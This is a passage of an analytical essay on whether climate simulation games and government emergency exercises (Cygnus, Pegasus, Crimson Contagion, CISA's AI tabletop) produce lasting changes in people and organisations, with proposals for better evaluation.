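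About 290 people completed surveys before and after their session. They became better at telling effective policies from weak ones, and learned in particular that planting trees and removing carbon dioxide from the air by machine do little to cut emissions in the near term. Landmann and colleagues' students, who used En-ROADS alone for eight minutes, had shifted in the opposite direction on carbon removal. The difference may be due to the facilitator, who can ask a group why a popular idea barely changes the temperature curve, though the two studies also differed in their players and session length.

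These surveys covered only the period around the session. The evidence on later behaviour comes from interviews with 42 people, or 4% of the participants. Most said they had taken climate-related action or were planning to. Their examples ranged from cutting their own emissions to setting an internal carbon price, by which a company charges its departments for their emissions. MIT Sloan's *Interactive simulation motivates climate action at the top* (2026) also groups together steps that people "had taken or planned to take", so it does not separate those who had acted from those who only intended to.

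An earlier conference abstract by members of the group, *Can simulated climate action motivate real-world decision-making*, has the same difficulty. It reports that every interviewee intended to act, and that one of the planned actions was a $100 million fund for clean technology. If somebody did start that fund because of an En-ROADS session, it may have done more for the climate than all the other reported actions together. To check whether the session led to the fund, the researchers could ask a year later whether it exists and when its founder first proposed it.

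#### Twelve World Climate players

For *Participatory approaches enhance a sense of urgency and collective efficacy* (2023), Hensel, Bryan and colleagues interviewed people who had played World Climate in 2019 through programmes for disadvantaged school and college students. The interviews took place between two weeks and nine months after play. In their summary of the work, *How participatory simulation motivates climate action*, Hensel and colleagues report that all the interviewees said they had taken real-world action because of the game.

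The 100% figure covers only 12 people. The researchers invited only the nine or ten players from each of four sessions whose sense of urgency had risen most, 39 in all, and 12 agreed to talk. This is a more extreme version of the invented example, because the researchers picked players whom the game had moved and then heard only from the third who agreed to be interviewed. Rooney-Varga and Rath, who had also evaluated World Climate in 2018, co-wrote the study.

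The interviews are more useful for understanding how the game affects people than how often it does. Hensel and colleagues wanted to know which parts of the game the players thought had mattered, and they limit their conclusions to the people they interviewed. The players pointed to the combination of group deliberation and the climate model. Many also came away thinking they could achieve something as a group, which the researchers call collective efficacy.

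The results were less encouraging for Climate Fresk, a three-hour game in which players arrange cards on the causes and effects of climate change. In UWE Bristol's *How to stop worrying and love climate action with Climate Fresk*, Giorgio Graffino describes interviews with a few participants a week after two public workshops. They had enjoyed the game and thought they knew more, but said it had only reinforced what they already believed about solutions and had not changed their sense of being able to do something. All of them were already well informed about the climate before they came.

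Graffino and his supervisor also surveyed 38 people who run Climate Fresk workshops in Britain. Around 90% said that belonging to the community of facilitators inspired them to act, and they mentioned ethical banking, political activism and changes at work. Facilitators liked the game enough to train to run it, so we can infer little about ordinary players from their answers. But the survey suggests that continued contact with other committed people may matter more than the workshop itself.

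### Actions that somebody else can count

In the French trial, students who entered the €100 draw could promise part of any winnings to Réseau Action Climat, a French climate organisation. Control students promised about €32 on average. Those who had just taken the workshop promised €2.55 less, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students did not give more after reading that the organisation campaigned against beef or air travel either, although the researchers had predicted they would.

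Bradley and colleagues suggest that students may have thought they had little chance of winning. If so, promising to donate cost them almost nothing, and the test was a poor measure of what they would give up. But the promise was also the only outcome in the trial that involved giving anything up, and the workshop showed no benefit on it. Students may support a beef tax because everybody would pay it, but see no reason to donate privately.

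*The Effect of Interactive Climate Policy Simulation with En-ROADS* compares almost 1.7 million public tweets from 140 policymakers who had used the simulator and 447 who had not. After using it, policymakers tweeted more about the urgency of climate change and about the more effective policies. Those who chose to take part already tended to tweet more about the climate, so the researchers also adjusted for each person's usual habits and for the month. They report that the increase in tweets about urgency remained.

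An earlier version of the analysis, with a smaller matched control group, had found no significant change in how often the policymakers tweeted about climate change. The result seems to depend on how the researchers choose the comparison group and classify the tweets. Tweeting also takes little effort. Votes and bills would be better evidence, although a legislator casts few votes on climate policy in a year and her party strongly influences them.

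*Discovering the psychological building blocks underlying climate action* did not involve a game, but it went further. The team placed a colleague inside the partner organisations for a twelve-week programme, and she checked the names on every Zoom call against the list of participants. There was so little activism that the team used its closing interviews to ask people what had held them back. If the team had relied on a survey of intentions, it might well have reported a success.

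### What people keep from other games

Reviews of teaching games give a better idea of how long knowledge lasts. *A Meta-Analysis of the Cognitive and Motivational Effects of Serious Games* (Wouters, van Nimwegen and colleagues, 2013) pooled 39 studies, with 5,547 participants, that compared computer games made for teaching with ordinary instruction in the same material. Players were ahead by d = 0.29 straight after the lesson and by d = 0.36 on delayed tests.

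The higher figure comes from a smaller set of 17 comparisons, so it does not show that the advantage grows with time. Two of the largest effects were in a study with about 24 people in each comparison. Its players did worse than a group taught with slides on the same-day test, but about one standard deviation better on the delayed test. Most delays were between one and five weeks. The longest was 27 weeks, in a study of language teaching for young children, where the four groups were ahead by 0.10 to 0.34 on the same-day test and by 0.01 to 0.36 after the delay.

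Wouters and colleagues also cite a 2011 review of simulation games by Traci Sitzmann, who found some evidence that players retain what they learn. She found that games worked better when teachers combined them with other instruction, and that players who had only the game learned less than the comparison group. Wouters and colleagues likewise found a larger advantage for games with added teaching (0.41) than for games alone (0.20), and more learning from several sessions than from one. Most exercises on catastrophic risk consist of a single session, so these averages probably overstate how much players learn from them.

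Remembering something for five weeks is different from changing an attitude. *Video Games and Attitude Change*, a meta-analysis by Kolek, Ropovik and colleagues (2023), found that video games with a story shift players' attitudes to its subject. The average effect was 0.24 for attitudes that people state and 0.36 for those that researchers infer indirectly, for example from reaction times. Both are about as large as World Climate's gains.

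A controlled study by Kolek and others included a delayed test of people who had played *Czechoslovakia 38–89: Borderlands*, a game about the expulsion of Germans from Czechoslovakia after the Second World War. According to the abstract reproduced in University XP's *Can video games change attitudes towards history*, players became more critical of the expulsion than the control group did, both in general (d = −0.34) and on specific points (d = −0.53). On the delayed test, the specific change had held up fairly well (d = −0.44), but the general change had shrunk to −0.16 and was no longer statistically significant.

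If games about catastrophes work in the same way, a player might still believe months later that a government that loses its communications is helpless, even though her general view of AI risk has returned to what it was before the game. Organisers who ask only about general views would then conclude that the game had no lasting effect, while those who ask only about details from the story would overestimate its effect.

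### Nuclear, pandemic and AI games

The published accounts of the games people in this field rely on most often (Dark Winter, the International Crisis Wargame, SIGNAL, Intelligence Rising and RAND's AI exercises) include no measurements of what players believed or did weeks later, and nobody has shown in print that any change in the players lasted. Follow-ups of other exercises may exist, particularly for pandemics, because health agencies run so many pandemic exercises.

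The climate results carry over only in part. A student who leaves a climate workshop can change what she eats that evening. Nurses have even more chances to apply what they learn, and two weeks after the simulation described in *Patient safety in the 'Room of Horrors' simulation*, all but two participants said it had helped them in their clinical work. But an official who has played a nuclear crisis game may never face a real crisis. If quiet days affect people as they seem to affect the residents around Vesuvius, the game's effect on her sense of danger should wear off.

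AI poses the opposite problem. By the second survey, six months after a game, players will have read about new models and incidents that would have changed their estimates of the risk even if they had not played. A follow-up without a control group cannot separate the effect of the game from that of the news.

Organisers could use a waiting list to measure how much of a game's effect lasts. They would sign up twice as many groups as they can run at once, choose half at random to play now, and let the rest play three months later. Everybody would answer the same survey just before the late groups play. Comparing the two sets of answers would estimate how much of the game's effect remains after three months, because both sets of groups would have lived through the same period. The French trial could have done this if universities had let the researchers decide which workshops took place early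 and which late.

Detecting an effect as small as the French one, 0.16, would take many games. The formula used earlier for comparing two groups requires about 613 people per group. If each game has ten players, half of them reply, and answers within a game are correlated at 0.1, each group needs about 858 replies, or 172 games. An effect of 0.38, the size of World Climate's immediate gain in urgency, would require about 31 games per group, which could be feasible with RAND's two-hour format.

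The survey should also ask about actions that can be checked. It might ask officials whether they requested a briefing on the subject, put it on a meeting agenda or came to the next exercise, and students whether they applied for a course or a job in the field. The organisers could check a random tenth of the answers against minutes, calendars and attendance lists, as the activism researchers did with their Zoom calls, to find out how far to trust the rest.

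## Whether organisations act on what an exercise showed

Governments mostly pay for exercises to change organisations, through a rewritten plan, a larger stockpile or a new law. But an official can learn a lasting lesson from an exercise and still change nothing because another ministry controls the budget she would need. Someone also has to follow up on the lesson after the debriefing, when the players have gone back to their ordinary jobs.

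### From a note to a repeat exercise

The standard American method is the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP), guidance from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). *HSEEP Volume III*, a 2007 manual, sets out the steps. Players hold a short discussion, called a hot wash, on the day of the exercise. Evaluators draft the after-action report and try to trace each failure to its root cause. Within a month, the planners and the organisations involved meet for a full day to correct the draft and agree an improvement plan. Each item in the plan, called a corrective action, has an owner and a completion date. A programme manager collects progress reports, which highlight missed targets, and a later exercise tests whether the change works.

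The manual gives "Train on the alert and warning process" as an example of a corrective action that is too vague. The better version names the staff who need training and the skill they need to learn, reading the siren system's printouts. Since 2020, corrective actions must also be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound, according to FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) 2020 Revision Information Sheet* (2020).

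In the earlier invented example, nobody in a smallpox exercise could say who may order Texas to reopen its border. Under HSEEP, that lesson might be handled as follows.

| Step | What happens to the lesson |
|---|---|
| After-action conference | Federal and Texan officials confirm that nobody knew the answer, and that a real staff would not have known it either |
| Corrective action | The Justice Department will write two pages on who has the authority and under which law |
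| Owner and deadline | A named lawyer will finish the draft by 1 March, and every governor's office will confirm receipt by 1 June |
| Tracking | The programme manager reports in April that the draft is late |
| Repeat exercise | Players face a closed border again, and an evaluator times how long they take to name the right official |

A lesson can fail at any of these steps. If each of the five succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of lessons (0.8⁵ = 0.33) would get through all of them. The owner's step is probably the most likely to fail, because the exercise team cannot order anybody to act. Under the manual, the leaders of the participating organisations remain responsible for that, and a busy lawyer may reasonably leave a question about a fictional epidemic until last.

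HSEEP also relies on organisers knowing what players ought to do. Under *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), organisers keep a master list of scripted events with the expected response to each. If players don't take an expected action, controllers can send a "contingency inject" that gives them another chance. This works for a stadium evacuation exercise, but one about a rogue AI has no agreed right answers.

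### Cygnus and the pandemic that followed

Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was the British government's last big influenza exercise before Covid-19. Over three days, more than 950 people from government departments, the health service, local emergency planning and prisons responded to the seventh week of an imagined pandemic that would kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. The after-action report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic, and listed 22 lessons. Local responders, for instance, doubted that social care could absorb the patients hospitals planned to discharge to make room. In spring 2020, hospitals discharged thousands of patients to care homes to free beds.

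The government acted on some of the lessons from Cygnus. Officials drafted emergency legislation for an influenza pandemic, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Act of March 2020. But evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry showed that the government had completed fewer than half of the 22 lessons by June 2020. Officials had paused some pandemic work to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. The inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) found that governments had not learned enough from past exercises. Few outsiders could press for the missing work, because the government published the Cygnus report only in October 2020, after a newspaper had obtained a copy.

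Completing all 22 lessons would still have left a large gap in Britain's preparations. Trust the Evidence's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry*, a blog post critical of the Inquiry, quotes its finding that no exercise had covered mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or lockdowns. These measures became the main parts of the British response. Planners had prepared for influenza, and Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that Sally Davies, a former chief medical officer, regretted relying on that model. An improvement plan can only fix problems that come up in the exercise, so the choice of scenario limited what the government could learn.

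### Pegasus and the new deadlines

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended a UK-wide exercise at least every three years, covering every stage of a pandemic from the first outbreak to multiple waves over several years. According to Civil Service World, it also wants each government to publish its findings within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six, and to keep all the reports in one archive.

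Exercise Pegasus, in the autumn of 2025, was the first big test. A ministerial statement (Parallel Parliament, 2025) called it the largest simulation of a pandemic in UK history, with every government department taking part. According to a later statement (Parallel Parliament, 2025), the scenario was a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Players worked through its emergence, containment and mitigation on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October, and the government planned to exercise recovery in 2026. Pegasus covered much more of a pandemic's course than Cygnus, and its virus was neither an influenza virus nor a coronavirus, the families that had dominated British planning and recent experience.

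The UK Government published its *Pandemic preparedness strategy* in March 2026, less than five months after the last of those three days. The strategy replaced an influenza strategy from 2011 and drew on early findings from Pegasus. Its measures include a review of the data that decision-makers need and larger stocks of the chemicals and equipment needed for testing, according to the UK Government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*. The £1 billion is for health protection as a whole, so it does not measure what Pegasus achieved.

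The results are mixed when judged by the Inquiry's timetable. Counting from 30 October 2025, the findings were due by the end of January 2026 and the action plan by the end of April. The strategy arrived in time to serve as the action plan. But in January a minister told the House of Lords that the findings would come in a post-exercise report the following winter, more than a year after the main exercise (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Ministers could reply that the exercise was unfinished until its recovery phase, planned for summer 2026, which would make the delay much shorter.

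The government announced remedies before publishing the problems they were meant to solve. This order matters more than the delay, because outsiders reading the strategy could not check whether it dealt with what went wrong in Pegasus. Britain had also just had a real shortage of tests, so officials might have built up the same stocks without any exercise. The strategy itself draws on the pandemic and the Inquiry as well as on Pegasus.

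### Crimson Contagion and ten years of American exercises

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran its own large influenza exercise, Crimson Contagion, just before Covid-19. A City of Chicago presentation (2019) lists its four events, held between January and August 2019. In the scenario, tourists spread a new influenza virus from China. By the time officials declared a pandemic, 47 days after the first outbreak, they expected 110 million Americans to fall ill, according to HuffPost.

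HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes an exercise in which players could not agree on who was in charge and states did not know which channel to use to ask for supplies. Evaluators also doubted that manufacturers could meet the demand for protective equipment and ventilators in a global pandemic. The report is dated January 2020, five months after the exercise's final event and the month the first American Covid-19 cases appeared. HHS officials later told auditors that they had not had time to address the findings because they were responding to the pandemic.

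The Trump administration did little about many of the lessons, as HuffPost reported in its summary of a *New York Times* investigation. This is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems, because HHS could not have rebuilt the supply chain for masks in five months. But if it had held the after-action conference in September and started on the improvement plan then, it might have settled who would lead and how states should request supplies.

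Records covering many years are a fairer test of whether organisations act on what exercises show. For *Biodefense: After-Action Findings and COVID-19 Response Revealed Opportunities to Strengthen Preparedness* (2021), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, looked at 74 exercises on biological threats that federal agencies held between 2009 and 2019. It found after-action reports or similar documents for only 42 of them. For the rest, agencies variously said they had written no report, could find no record of one or had no authority to release it.

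GAO's auditors then read 19 after-action reports closely, 11 from exercises and eight from real outbreaks. They counted 155 problems that involved more than one federal department:

- 54 concerned the coordination of the response and its resources.
- 52 concerned the management of information.
- 22 concerned plans, exercises and capabilities.
- 27 concerned other matters, such as public messaging.

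The same kinds of problem appeared throughout the ten years and again during Covid-19. Officials at all four departments that GAO examined said there was no government-wide mechanism to make agencies carry out corrective actions. Representatives of two public health associations worried that lessons were lost when administrations changed.

The recurrence suggests that agencies often fail to act on lessons, but GAO's method cannot show how often. The auditors chose the 19 reports by judgement and did not check whether agencies had completed particular corrective actions. Their categories are also so broad that an agency could fix the coordination problem found in one exercise, meet a different one in the next, and still seem to have learned nothing. Officials from the Department of Homeland Security gave a similar explanation, saying that organisers usually design a new exercise around a gap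 the previous one had exposed, and that preparedness had improved steadily since the influenza pandemic of 2009. Agencies had also revised their response plans after exercises and outbreaks. To tell whether agencies failed to act on lessons or met new problems, somebody would have to follow individual corrective actions, such as the lawyer's two pages on state borders, from one exercise to the next.

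American exercises had gaps like those in Britain. Of the 28 exercises whose reports named the capabilities they tested, none listed supply chain security. Past exercises had also assumed that HHS would lead the response to a pandemic, but FEMA took over in March 2020. Officials in one state told GAO that before Covid-19, some localities were reluctant to join exercises about an event they thought would never happen.

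### When a change does follow

Follow-through looks better in a case from AI security. In June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks, held a four-hour tabletop exercise on an attack involving an AI system. More than 50 specialists from government and industry took part. CISA said beforehand that the exercise would inform a playbook, which it planned to publish by the end of the year, on how companies and agencies should work together in such incidents. It ran a second exercise in September and published the playbook in January 2025.

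CISA's playbook had an owner and a deadline, and it was only about two weeks late. But CISA had decided to write it before the exercises, so its existence does not show that they changed anything. If CISA published the draft from before the June exercise, readers could compare it with the final text and see what the players contributed. The playbook is also voluntary, and it is meant for sharing information about cyberattacks. It gives no instructions for a committee facing AI agents that spread by themselves, as in Robot Insurgency.

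Paul Bracken, a political scientist at Yale, writes in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012) that the shock of a war game led US officials to abandon several strategies for countering the Soviet military build-up. The game, Proud Prophet, began on 20 June 1983 and ran in real time. Schelling designed it to test the strategies then on offer, which included firing a nuclear weapon as a demonstration, fighting a limited nuclear war and striking the Soviet leadership. In Bracken's account, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff secretly took part, and limited nuclear strikes grew into a war that killed half a billion people in its opening exchanges.

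If the defence secretary did play, the claim is more plausible than most, since he could act on the lesson without waiting for anyone to read a report. But the public record does not establish the claim. The Pentagon has released an after-action report with large parts blacked out, and a report on a game can show only what the players did, not what officials decided months later. The formal guidance on nuclear weapons is evidence against the claim. President Reagan signed a directive in October 1981 that called for the ability to prevail in a prolonged nuclear war, and it stayed in force until President Clinton replaced it in 1997.

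Officials may still have stopped advocating limited nuclear war while leaving the directive alone. Reagan's public tone towards Moscow softened from January 1984, but by then he had also heard reports that a NATO exercise in November 1983 had alarmed the Soviet leadership. The timing therefore fits more than one explanation, as it does with Dark Winter and vaccination policy. A memo in which an official cited Proud Prophet as a reason for rejecting a strategy would be much better evidence than the dates.

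### What reviews of emergency exercises measured

Single cases are always open to this kind of dispute, so it would help to compare how organisations that run exercises and those that don't perform in real emergencies. Researchers have hardly studied this. The best-known review, *What Is the Value of Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises?* by Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues (2017), mostly covers studies that asked participants how much they had learned or how ready they felt, or that reported gaps in plans the exercise had exposed. Very few examined how the same people or organisations handled a real emergency afterwards.

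Later work has mostly continued in this way. Skryabina, Betts and Reedy (2020), in *Evaluation of emergency preparedness exercises*, designed a questionnaire for comparing exercises that measures staff perceptions. Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS) for healthcare providers*, reviewed cheap hospital exercises that staff play without a live drill. They concluded that these exercises give practice in communication, teamwork and decisions, and expose gaps in plans, much as full-scale drills do at far greater cost. This is useful to a hospital choosing between the two, but it doesn't show that either saves lives.

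For 2001 to 2021, *Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters* found only 20 eligible studies of drills with real people and equipment. Ghanawi's *Simulation exercises for disaster preparedness* summarises another review, of 29 articles, which called exercises an excellent tool for improving disaster planning and asked for more rigorous evaluation. *The Effectiveness of Table-Top Exercises in Improving Pandemic Crisis Preparedness* reports that 86% of the countries it covers used tabletop exercises, and argues that these are effective only if somebody implements the recommendations.

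Well-run health departments probably hold more exercises and would also cope better even without them, so a fair comparison needs random assignment. England has 38 local resilience forums, the partnerships of police, councils and health bodies that plan for emergencies. The government could randomly choose half of them for a yearly exercise with a tracked improvement plan and leave the others as they are. It could then compare how quickly each group responded to floods and measles outbreaks, which happen often enough to count. By the formula used earlier, a trial with 19 forums on each side could reliably detect only an effect of about d = 0.9 or more. Measuring each forum several times before and after the exercises began would allow it to detect smaller effects. Results from these ordinary emergencies might not carry over to a pandemic.

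### Do exercises stand in for preparation?

Trust the Evidence dismisses Britain's exercises as "futile" and argues that governments need analyses of which measures work and at what cost. It is right that an exercise cannot show whether lockdowns work, but such analyses would not have revealed that local responders doubted the plan to move hospital patients into social care. Cygnus did reveal those doubts, and the government was at fault for what it did afterwards.

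In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke argued that organisations write "fantasy documents", plans for disasters they have little hope of managing, partly to persuade the public and themselves that they are in control. An exercise could serve the same purpose. A minister who has spent a day in a pandemic exercise may feel that she has dealt with the problem and turn to something else, and she can reassure Parliament by citing the thousands of people who took part.

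The record is consistent with the argument that exercises replace preparation, but does not prove it. If exercises did replace preparation, governments that held fewer of them would prepare more, and none of the reviews tested that. Competition for staff and money is enough to explain why Cygnus's lessons were left unfinished, and the officials who paused the work would have had at least as much reason to neglect pandemics without any exercises. The more immediate danger is that officials count exercises because they are easy to count. A government can meet a target of one exercise every three years without taking any corrective action, so the Inquiry's six-month deadline for an action plan matters more than how often exercises are held.

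Defenders of exercises reply that after-action reports miss the main benefit, which is that officials who have spent a day together know whom to ring, what the other agency can do and which words it uses differently. Some evidence supports this. Ratwatte and colleagues found that studies report practice in communication and teamwork as a benefit, and GAO's auditors counted 70 strengths that involved more than one department as well as the 155 problems. A health official who already knows her counterpart at FEMA may need only one phone call to solve a problem that neither agency's plan covers.

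However, these contacts last only as long as people stay in their jobs, and a change of government can end many of them at once. They are also easier to measure than their defenders suggest. Before an exercise and again six months later, organisers could ask participants, and colleagues who did not play, for the name and phone number of the person they would call in each of five other agencies, then check the answers. If the participants did much better, the exercise would have had a real benefit even if every recommendation had stalled.

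HSEEP's manual has organisers send the final report only to people on an agreed list, to protect sensitive information, while the British Inquiry wants reports published unless national security prevents it. Publication lets outsiders press for unfinished work, which they could not do with Cygnus. But the National Academies list worries about liability among the barriers to insightful after-action reports in the United States, and officials who expect the press to report their mistakes have a reason to keep them out of the record. Organisers could publish the corrective actions, the office responsible for each and their current status, but keep the account of who said what private.

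AI companies are the most secretive about their exercises. Press reports in October 2026 described them holding private exercises, but outsiders do not know how often they do so, what scenarios they use or whether anybody with the power to halt a training run takes part. Outsiders also don't know whether the companies write improvement plans or test the same weakness twice. RAND at least publishes what the players in its AI exercises asked for. A company has an advantage over RAND and most governments, because the people taking part may be able to order a change the same day. But it also has commercial and legal reasons not to record that its staff failed to contain an AI in an exercise, especially if the same failure might later happen in reality.
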